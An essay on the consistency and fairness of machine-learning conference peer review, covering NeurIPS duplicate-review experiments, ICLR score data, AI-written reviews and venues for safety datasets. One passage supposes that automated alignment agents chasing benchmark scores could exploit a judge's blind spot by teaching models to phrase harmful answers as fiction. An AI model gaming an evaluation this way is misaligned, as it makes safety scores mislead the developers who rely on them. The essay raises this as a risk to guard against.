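In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured the role of chance in its reviewing by having two independent committees judge about a tenth of its submissions. The figures below come from the counts in *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026).

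| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds mild, while replacing half of the accepted papers sounds alarming, but both figures describe the same result. Let *d* be the share of papers on which the committees disagree and *a* the share that each accepts. Each committee is the only one to accept about *d*/2 of the papers, so the share of its accepted papers that the other would turn down is

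*d* / (2*a*).

With *d* = 23.0% and *a* = 22.7%, this is 50.6%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, the report on the 2021 experiment, suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

The committees still did much better than a lottery. Cohen's kappa is about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. Of the 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021, 118 had been withdrawn by their authors. Excluding those, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 18% for a paper that one committee rejected. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers, almost the same rate as in 2014, although the conference had grown about fivefold.

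Neither experiment measured how consistently reviewers judge datasets. The D&B track did not exist in 2014, and in 2021 it had its own two submission rounds, so it almost certainly fell outside the second experiment. A few dataset papers submitted to the main conference may have been among the duplicates, but neither experiment has separate results for them.

Reviewers may disagree more about datasets. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, revisited their experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and concluded from a simulation that this subjectivity caused the inconsistency. The D&B chairs call the merit of a dataset "highly subjective", so the subjective share could well be higher in their track.

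The narrower range of scores could also make chance more important. Suppose the merit of papers varies with standard deviation *σ*<sub>q</sub>, each reviewer adds an independent error with standard deviation *σ*<sub>e</sub>, and a committee averages *k* reviews. The correlation between two committees' averages is then

*r* = *σ*<sub>q</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>q</sub>² + *σ*<sub>e</sub>²/*k*).

With four reviewers, *σ*<sub>q</sub> = 0.8 and *σ*<sub>e</sub> = 1, the correlation is 0.72. If scores and errors are normally distributed, two committees that each accept the top quarter will disagree on about 19% of papers, and each will reject 38% of the papers the other accepts. If *σ*<sub>q</sub> is only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.50 and these figures rise to 26% and 52%. But scores can also be close together because reviewers agree more, which would make decisions more consistent. NeurIPS could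 find out which is the case by having two committees review some of its dataset papers.

Huang tried to estimate the noise at ICLR without duplicate reviews, using public scores for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. The method has three steps:

1. A statistical model separates differences in quality between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper. Quality accounts for 38% to 58% of the variation, depending on the year.
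2. A second model learns from past decisions how the average and spread of a paper's scores affect its chance of acceptance.
3. A simulation gives each paper two new sets of reviewers and counts how often the decisions differ.

The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers when they had as many reviewers as ICLR used. Adding reviewers reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. For 2025, disagreement was 30.3% with two reviewers per committee, 26.7% with three and 24.2% with four. Huang found no robust trend over the years.

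These estimates are probably a little low. When Huang simulated 2021 with four reviewers and the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with the 26.6% that NeurIPS measured. One likely reason is that ICLR publishes scores after the discussion, when reviewers have moved closer together, and the model wrongly counts this as agreement about quality. Another is that the simulation assumes area chairs are perfectly predictable; adding chance to their decisions raised the figure to 25.7%. Huang describes the main results as exploratory, and they include no separate estimate for datasets.

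### The same score in different research areas

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether papers with the same average score have the same chance of acceptance whatever their topic. It uses 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, with topics identified from titles and abstracts. Adding the topic to the score and year improved predictions of the decision, though the evidence is not overwhelming. In the strictest test, an improvement that large would occur by chance about 2.8% of the time if topics made no difference.

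Their most striking comparison is between papers on two topics that scored from 4 to 6. ICLR accepted 19.0% of those on graph contrastive learning, a way of training models on network data, and 53.8% of those on object-centric learning, in which models represent a scene as separate objects. The pair is extreme and the score range is wide. Across all topics, ICLR accepted 15.4% of papers averaging near 4.5 and 48.0% of those near 5.5. If the graph papers were mostly near the bottom of the range and the object-centric papers near the top, that alone could explain most of the gap.

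Narrower ranges avoid this problem. The table gives the percentage of papers accepted within 0.125 points of each average score.

| Average score | All papers | Five topics with the highest rates | Five topics with the lowest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| 4.5 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 3.6 |
| 5.0 | 29.6 | 52.6 | 6.6 |
| 5.5 | 48.0 | 69.6 | 23.8 |
| 6.0 | 73.5 | 87.0 | 49.1 |

The gap at 5.0 is 46 percentage points, but picking the extremes from 55 topics exaggerates it. If every topic had 80 papers in this range and the same true acceptance rate of 30%, chance alone would put the top five about 18 points above the bottom five.

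The table also combines years in which a 5.0 meant different things. As Kargaran and colleagues note, reviewers could choose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2025 but from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in 2026. The 2026 scores also predate the authors' replies, because ICLR reset them after the OpenReview leak. Fast-growing topics have more papers from 2026, so they may look favoured partly because of these differences.

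In 2026, the median gap between two topics at a score of about 5.0 was 6.2 points. With 80 papers per topic, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 5 points even if all topics had the same true rate. The typical true difference between topics may therefore be small, and Xu and colleagues' test of all topics together is better evidence than a comparison of any two.

Even a large and real gap between areas in acceptance rates at the same score would not show which decisions were wrong. Suppose reviewers in one area give half a point more than others for work of the same quality. An area chair who knows this should require a higher score there, so correct decisions will produce different acceptance rates at 5.0. Area chairs also read the reviews, and can see that a 5 reflects a fatal flaw in one paper and a missing table in another. But they may also prefer fashionable topics, which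 would produce the same gap.

Xu and colleagues make a similar point, and they tested some simple explanations. After they adjusted for each area's average score and spread of scores, 79% of the differences in acceptance rates between areas remained. Reviewers' confidence also did not explain which topics needed higher scores. Finding which decisions were wrong would require a further test, such as having reviewers from several areas judge the same papers.

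The study has no same-score comparison for datasets, benchmarks or safety. It reports that submissions in ICLR's datasets and benchmarks area grew by 459% from 2024 to 2026, while the area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points. This was only slightly more than the fall for the whole conference, from about 31% to 28.5%. The acceptance rate for research on LLM judges fell further, from 41.7% in 2025 to 29.1% in 2026, as submissions tripled. A 2024 area for research on society and fairness was among the three most disadvantaged, but it was unclear which papers belonged in it.

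Matching reviewers to the type of contribution may help. Xu and colleagues point to ACL 2023, where the organisers did this deliberately and an earlier disadvantage for less mainstream contributions did not persist. The contribution types in the NeurIPS E&D track would allow similar matching, so that people who have built datasets review dataset submissions.

### What authors' replies can change

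Most scores stay the same after authors reply. Kargaran and colleagues compared ICLR scores from before and after the discussion and found that 81% were unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Nearly all the rest went up, most often from 5 to 6, and about 1% went down.

These changes still matter because many papers are close to the cut-off. In 2025 the average score rose for about half of all papers, and ICLR accepted 55.7% of those, compared with 7.8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. Nearly nine in ten accepted papers had a higher average after the discussion than before it. But a higher score may not improve a paper's rank when the scores of most competing papers also rise. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the discussion fell out of that group afterwards.

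This pattern fits with replies helping borderline papers, especially when authors provide evidence, but it doesn't prove that the replies caused the acceptances, since reviewers may raise their scores more readily for papers they already liked. Kargaran and colleagues found that clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, and that scores usually stayed the same when the defence was vague. For a safety benchmark, such evidence could be confidence intervals or a check of the LLM judge against human labels, both of which authors can often produce within days.

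Reviewers also influence each other. The other reviewers' scores were one of the best predictors of whether a reviewer would change their own, and the average disagreement between reviewers fell by 9% to 10% during the discussion. For papers ICLR chose as talks, it fell by 41% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Some of this will be reviewers learning from colleagues about points they had missed, and some may be pressure to conform. The data can't separate the two, because every reviewer could see the other reviews.

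Jung and colleagues found that more author responses went with higher acceptance rates for papers with low scores, but lower rates for papers that already had high scores. Long arguments over a strong paper may well signal a serious objection, so staying silent wouldn't necessarily help.

### How predictable decisions are

After discussion, a paper's average score usually determines whether it is accepted. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) predicted ICLR 2025 decisions with a single rule that accepted every paper with an average above 5.8. The rule was right 90.7% of the time, and more complicated models that used only the scores were barely more accurate. Predicting rejection for every paper would have been right about 68% of the time, because Wen counted papers withdrawn after review as rejected.

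The text of the reviews predicts decisions less accurately than the scores do. The best model that read only the text was right 81% of the time. Wen attributes this to politeness, since even the reviews of rejected papers contained more positive words than negative ones. Researchers whose dataset was rejected may therefore have given too much weight to a reviewer calling it an "important resource".

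Predictions were little better than guesses for borderline papers with conflicting scores. Wen found that rejected papers in this group often had mostly favourable scores and one very low one. For example, scores of 8, 6, 6 and 3 have the same average as 6, 6, 6 and 5, but the 3 reflects a strong objection that the area chair has to resolve. Jung and colleagues similarly found that ICLR accepted 35.4% of borderline papers with mainly positive comments but only 18.8% of those with mainly negative ones. Reviewers' stated confidence made no meaningful difference.

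Alignment dataset papers are especially at risk of getting one low score, because a reviewer may object to the whole type of paper. Three ICLR reviewers may like a preference dataset while the fourth gives it a 3 for having no new algorithm. The authors then have to persuade the area chair that the objection reflects the reviewer's taste rather than an error in the paper.

Predicting decisions from the paper alone is much harder. Konan and colleagues' best model was right for 68% of ICLR papers in a test set where guessing would get 50%. They used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment to estimate that the best possible predictor would be right about 80% of the time, since even someone who knew every paper's exact chance of acceptance could not predict the random part of each decision. For papers with middling ratings, their models did little better than chance.

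The 91% and 68% figures measure different things. Scores predict the decision well because area chairs mostly follow them, but a different set of reviewers might have given different scores. So even when decisions are highly predictable from the scores, a conference that reran its review process could reverse its decision on a fifth or more of its papers.

### Review quality and the ICLR 2026 disruption

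Many researchers believe reviews have become worse as conferences have grown. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for this decline in reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. They usually sampled 1,000 reviews per conference and year, and measured how much each review covered, how clear its instructions to authors were, and how closely it referred to the paper. They found no consistent decline in the median, or in the best or worst tenth of reviews.

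Their combined score correlated with human ratings at 0.5 to 0.8, which is reasonable for an automatic measure. But it does not measure whether a reviewer's criticism is correct. A long, specific but mistaken demand for a new baseline would score well, and so would a fluent review by a language model. The samples from NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review also come mostly from accepted papers.

Even if average review quality has not changed, there are far more bad reviews than there used to be. ICLR had about 1,500 reviews in 2017 and 76,139 in 2026. If 5% were useless in both years, that would be 75 in 2017 and about 3,800 in 2026. The lowest-scoring review in Kuznetsov and colleagues' sample, from ICLR 2019, read in full "I will add it tomorrow". The reviewer gave the paper a marginally favourable rating and never added anything to the review.

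According to ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote the 2026 reviews, an average of 4.2 each. The organisers also checked for references to papers that do not exist, a common result of using language models to write. Their automated search produced many false alarms, so at least three people examined each paper with flagged references. These checks contributed to an unusually high number of desk rejections, 779.

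On 27 November 2025, midway through the discussion, ICLR learned of the OpenReview flaw that led it to reset the year's scores. OpenReview fixed the flaw about an hour later, but someone had already collected details of more than 10,000 submissions. ICLR wrote in its response to the incident that people outside the review process harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. It also had reports that the flaw might have been exploited since 11 November, so it could not trust any score change since then.

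The newly assigned area chairs had to read the original reviews and the discussion so far, then work out how the discussion would probably have ended. ICLR gave them until 6 January and put them in groups of three to consult on difficult cases. Starting again with new reviewers would have been the simplest solution, but ICLR judged that the extra work would be unreasonable and would disrupt other conferences.

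When authors had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score, the increase was lost but the written exchange remained, so a careful area chair could still take it into account. Decisions depended more than usual on area chairs' judgement, because many accepted papers normally have their scores raised during discussion. Acceptance still followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as usual, which suggests that the overall standard held up but can't show that the same papers would have been accepted without the disruption.

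### Reviews written with language models

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that ChatGPT had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. They compared how often adjectives appeared in those reviews, in older human reviews, and in reviews they had generated with AI. They did not try to identify individual AI-modified reviews, which is unreliable.

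Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of generated ones and 1.4% of the new ones. If *α* is the generated share of the new sentences, then

(1 − *α*) × 1% + *α* × 5% = 1.4%,

so *α* is 10%. The real method combines many adjectives, including "meticulous", which was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence at ICLR 2024 as before. Estimates for the four conferences studied ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%.

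Reviewers used ChatGPT more in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in low-confidence reviews, and when they did not respond to authors' replies. They used it less in reviews that cited other research. This suggests that some reviewers used it to save time on papers they did not know well, although it can also help a careful reviewer write better English.

Pangram estimated that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. The two figures can't show a precise trend, because one counts sentences with substantial changes and the other counts whole reviews. But generating an entire review relies on a model more than editing a sentence does, so model use has very probably grown a lot.

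Liang and colleagues also found that reviews were more alike where model use was higher. This could make committees look more consistent without making them more accurate. If two of four reviewers paste a paper into the same model and submit the output, the area chair receives four reviews but only about three independent opinions. If the model's output tends to include a request for more baselines, that request will look like a consensus.

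A reviewer who gives a model only the dataset paper gets a review that doesn't cover the data, so nobody may notice that the labels are poor. A reviewer who also uploads samples from a gated safety dataset may break its conditions of access.

ICLR and NeurIPS have responded differently. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as fully generated. Area chairs then judged whether those reviews were good, and reviewers they repeatedly flagged for poor reviews lose their place in the reviewer pool. This avoids punishing someone for a detector's mistake, but a plausible generated review can get through.

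The E&D track's 2026 ban on any use of language models by reviewers is simpler, and authors can cite it in complaints. But it is hard to enforce, because reviewers can reword the output, and it rules out some uses that might improve reviews. Konan and colleagues cite a study in which 27% of reviewers who received feedback from a language model revised their reviews.

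## Do these norms help or hinder safety research?

A conference's decision matters less if people use a dataset whatever reviewers think of it. Anthropic released HH-RLHF with a preprint in 2022 and seems never to have published it at a conference, yet developers have trained over 200 models on it. Hugging Face trained its chatbot Zephyr on UltraFeedback in 2023, months before ICML accepted the UltraFeedback paper. AgentHarm was public about half a year before it appeared at ICLR.

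These are famous cases, and they don't show how many unreviewed datasets went unused. A better test would record, for every safety dataset from one year, when it first appeared in a developer's report and when, if ever, a conference accepted it. The 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts* would be a good starting point.

### How laboratories choose benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, built in Anthropic's fellowship programme, that try to fix one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model for about 30 minutes and tries to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

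They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already exist for many of them, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. Röttger and colleagues also looked at which safety datasets developers report using when they release models, and found that the choices were idiosyncratic and covered only a small fraction of those available. It is hard to tell from the reports whether conference acceptance influences these choices. Surveying the people who write the reports would be the simplest way to find out.

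### The case that the norms help

Developers and governments may rely on a benchmark that they have not checked themselves, so someone else should check it. The founders of the new Alignment Journal, who are otherwise critical of conferences, make part of this argument. They write that public communication about AI risks favours peer-reviewed research, and that a good filter would help outsiders such as funders recognise the best alignment results. It is reasonable to infer that the argument extends to governments, since a regulator with few specialists has even more reason to want outside review.

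Chen and colleagues' work adds to the case, though this too is an inference. Their agents look for whatever training improves the score. If a benchmark's judge overlooks harmful answers written as fiction, an agent might find a method that teaches the model to write them that way. The researchers guarded against such problems by also testing the models on a benchmark held out from the search and in longer conversations, which works unless those tests have the same fault.

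To judge whether these norms help safety research, we need to know how often reviewers catch a dataset's faults. Organisers could plant errors in a few test submissions and count how many the reviewers notice, but nobody seems to have done this for alignment datasets.

Reviewers certainly miss some errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to one in OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an early paper on training with preference data that NeurIPS published in 2020. The error concerns best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the best. The paper gives a formula for the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of picked answers is from the model's usual one:

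ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

We can derive the formula by ranking all possible answers by reward from 0 to 1, so that the rank *u* of a random answer is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of *n* answers then has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and the divergence is the average of ln(*nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) under that density. The formula follows because the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*.

But the derivation assumes that the model almost never gives the same answer twice. If it always gives the same answer to a prompt, picking the best of four changes nothing and the true divergence is 0, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula is therefore only an upper bound. Later studies of what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model relied on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no attempt to recheck those studies' results.

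Another argument for the norms is that they push authors towards human checks and usable releases. Vanschoren and colleagues make the point about releases in defending the new metadata rules. The audit of 60 NeurIPS datasets predates those rules, so it can't settle this, but repeating it on the 2026 papers would be a fair test.

The point about human checks is inferred from what reviewers request. ICLR keeps both the submitted and revised versions of papers, so someone could count how many safety datasets gained a human-labelled sample during review, but nobody seems to have done so.

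The best-supported claim is that a separate track gives credit for data work, as the D&B track's founders argued. In its first year, the track accepted about twelve times as many dataset and benchmark papers as NeurIPS had in one earlier year. Some of these papers would have appeared elsewhere anyway, but an increase that large is hard to explain without the track. The later growth is weaker evidence, because submissions to the main track rose by 75% between 2023 and 2025, while those to the D&B track doubled. None of these figures is specific to safety data.

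### The case that they hinder

#### New tests and maintained ones

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of earlier work because they don't care about the paper being criticized. They describe a researcher who had to argue hard to get a critique accepted at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), even though the journal explicitly invites reproducibility studies. Another researcher found that a new training algorithm looked good only because its authors had tuned the baseline badly. He explained this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it because he thought other researchers would not value it.

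These are anecdotes, as the paper acknowledges, and none is about a safety benchmark. The claim that reviewers' preference for novelty leaves safety benchmarks unmaintained is therefore an inference, supported mainly by the forum post about HarmBench. Researchers could test it better using ICLR's records. They could match papers that update an existing benchmark with papers that introduce a new one and received similar soundness scores, then compare acceptance rates.

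#### Months of delay

The founders of the Alignment Journal also complain that conferences are slow. For the NeurIPS E&D track in 2026, decisions came almost four months after reviewing started. Authors who were rejected and resubmitted straight to ICLR could expect a decision in mid-December at the earliest, more than six months after NeurIPS reviewing started.

Authors can post a preprint immediately, so a delay in publication need not stop others from using a benchmark. The delay matters more to doctoral students who need the publication and to users who would have benefited from a correction. Results also become outdated, and this damage could fairly be measured by how often a submission's ranking of leading models no longer holds for the models available at publication.

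Speeding up review might also make it worse. Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer than the several weeks reviewers get. If critics want review to be both faster and more thorough, the field will need more reviewers, better ones, or a way to correct papers after publication.

#### Costly requests

Reuel and colleagues and the 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks both raise the concern that demanding standards favour groups with more money. The claim that good safety datasets are rejected for this reason is again an inference. ICLR eventually reveals authors' names, so someone could test the claim there by finding papers whose reviewers asked for similar extra experiments. They could then compare company laboratories with small university groups on how many ran the experiments and how many had their papers accepted.

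#### Reviewers who don't know the threat

The Alignment Journal's founders call the conferences' reviewer pool "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They are promoting a rival to the conferences, but some conference organisers partly agree. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes a yearly conference's papers, admits that assigning all reviewers at once means choosing them by availability, "not necessarily expertise".

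Expertise in safety data includes knowledge of the threat. Suppose a benchmark tests whether models help people make biological weapons. A machine learning reviewer can check the confidence intervals and how well annotators agree on the labels, but probably not whether the questions cover the steps where a real attacker would get stuck. How often this leads to bad decisions is unknown. A study could help by giving the same papers to ordinary reviewers and to specialists in the threat, then comparing the flaws they find.

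AI reviewers may not fill the gap. The Alignment Journal summarises a trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review without a score. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and one of the biggest leads was in spotting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance, and whether a test covers the right threat is largely a question of significance. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

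### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct, concerns a central claim, helps later research and changes beliefs about an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to their paper, much as a journal links a correction.

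The proposal goes beyond reproducibility because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. One example is model collapse, the prediction that models trained on other models' output will quickly get worse. The experiments behind this prediction trained each new model only on output from the one before. When other researchers, including several of the proposal's authors, kept real data in the training set, they found little or no decline. A critique of an alignment dataset could similarly show, for instance, that a real gain in safety scores came from a model learning to give very short answers.

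There are good objections to a special track for critiques. Conferences already accept some strong critiques in their main tracks, and have given one an award. A special track might attract petty or hostile papers, and a refutation can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that strict criteria and replies from the original authors would limit the damage, and they suggest a pilot. Favouring critiques of influential papers would also overlook a flawed dataset that only a few developers use, even if one relies on it heavily.

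The 2026 scope of the E&D track covers part of the proposal. NeurIPS invites audits, reproductions and stress tests of earlier evaluations, as well as refinements of existing ones, so an updated safety benchmark is explicitly welcome. But the critique must concern evaluation. The track's FAQ directs theoretical negative results, such as counterexamples, to the main track, so a correction of the best-of-*n* formula would probably not fit. The announcement also doesn't mention links to the criticised paper or a role for its authors.

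The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018, meets another part of the proposal. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces that the challenge will be an official NeurIPS track for the first time. Papers can examine whether published claims are reproducible or hold more generally, but TMLR must accept them first. NeurIPS's newsletter (2026) limits the track to papers submitted to TMLR between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. Authors present their papers at the conference, but the papers don't count as NeurIPS proceedings papers.

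The table applies the rules of these tracks and the Alignment Journal to four hypothetical papers. The answers are interpretations of the rules, not actual decisions.

| Paper | E&D track | Reproducibility track | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new set of harmful requests | Yes | No | No |
| An improved version of an old refusal benchmark | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A replication that confirms a benchmark's ranking | Yes, if it is rigorous and informative | Yes, after acceptance by TMLR | Unlikely |
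| A counterexample to a published safety guarantee | Probably the main track instead | Unlikely | Yes |

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, especially work that might apply to future superintelligent ones. A paper's main claim should have significance that "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments qualify, as do negative results such as refutations of published work.

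Dataset papers do not fit this focus. The journal's list of common reasons for rejection without review includes "benchmark and dataset papers", along with tests of model capabilities or tendencies that make no theoretical or conceptual advance. A team with 50,000 carefully labelled preference pairs and no such advance therefore has to publish elsewhere. A dataset can still support a theoretical result, such as a proof that certain judge errors reverse the ranking of two models, by demonstrating the effect. The journal also welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

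Its most unusual feature is that it pays reviewers. The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and the Alignment Journal published a possible starting formula. In dollars, a review of a paper with *p* pages would earn

*m*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*s*,

where *m* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, *w* is the number of weeks before the four-week deadline, and *s* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the published summary and 0 otherwise. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. Pay by the page would suit datasets badly, because a short paper can come with a great deal of data to inspect.

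The founders consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable. At that rate, paying for reviews of all 1,995 submissions to the NeurIPS dataset track in 2025 would have cost about $6 million. An earlier trial at ODYSSEY, a small alignment conference, cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, so it can't show whether paying reviewers made the reviews better or faster.

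Under the founders' tentative plan, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't learn who reviewed them unless the journal accepts the paper. The discussion stays private, though authors could choose to publish it if their paper is rejected. Each accepted paper appears with a summary by one of its reviewers, which explains its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work and suggests who should read it. The summary would help readers more than a long public argument between authors and reviewers, but researchers who study peer review would have much less to work with than they do with ICLR's full records.

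The Alignment Journal also plans to let reviewers use language models, which the E&D track forbids. It expects to give reviewers an additional AI report only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that they don't simply adopt its conclusions.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its home page lists four papers under review, including a mathematical model of how imperfect training could lead to catastrophe and a critical review of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None presents a dataset. Two had no reviewers yet and a third had one of the two it needed, so it is too early to judge the journal's speed.

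### Doubts about a separate venue

A new journal needs many of the same specialists that the conferences are already short of. Some may prefer paid reviewing to unpaid work for NeurIPS or ICLR, and researchers who build safety datasets would then lose reviewers to a journal that will not publish their datasets. This is speculation, and the effect must be tiny for now, because the journal's four papers need nine reviewers in total, while the NeurIPS dataset track had 2,680 in 2025. Authors must also choose between the journal and the conferences for each paper, because the journal does not let them publish the same paper elsewhere. The founders have acknowledged that a badly run journal could waste researchers' time.

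Prestige is a bigger problem for young researchers, who need publications that employers recognise. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues want refutations to appear at the big conferences. They mention a critique in *Distill*, a respected online journal, that has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. This is weak evidence about the journal's effect on citations, because critiques may get fewer citations wherever they appear.

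A journal can gain some prestige from a conference. NeurIPS (2026) is featuring 88 journal papers at its December meeting, 64 of them from TMLR. The Reinforcement Learning Journal now accepts papers all year and expects authors to present them at the next conference. The Alignment Journal has no associated conference, though its founders say they could add one later.

A journal run by and for alignment researchers could also become insular, with reviewers who share the authors' assumptions about which risks matter. The Alignment Journal's first-year funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and at least one early reader thought its announcements assumed that readers already shared an alignment audience's worldview. On the other hand, its senior editors include a theoretical neuroscientist and a statistician.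 The founders want reviewers from neighbouring fields, and editors will usually invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggest. The journal plans to name most reviewers of accepted papers, so outsiders will be able to count how many of those named come from other fields.
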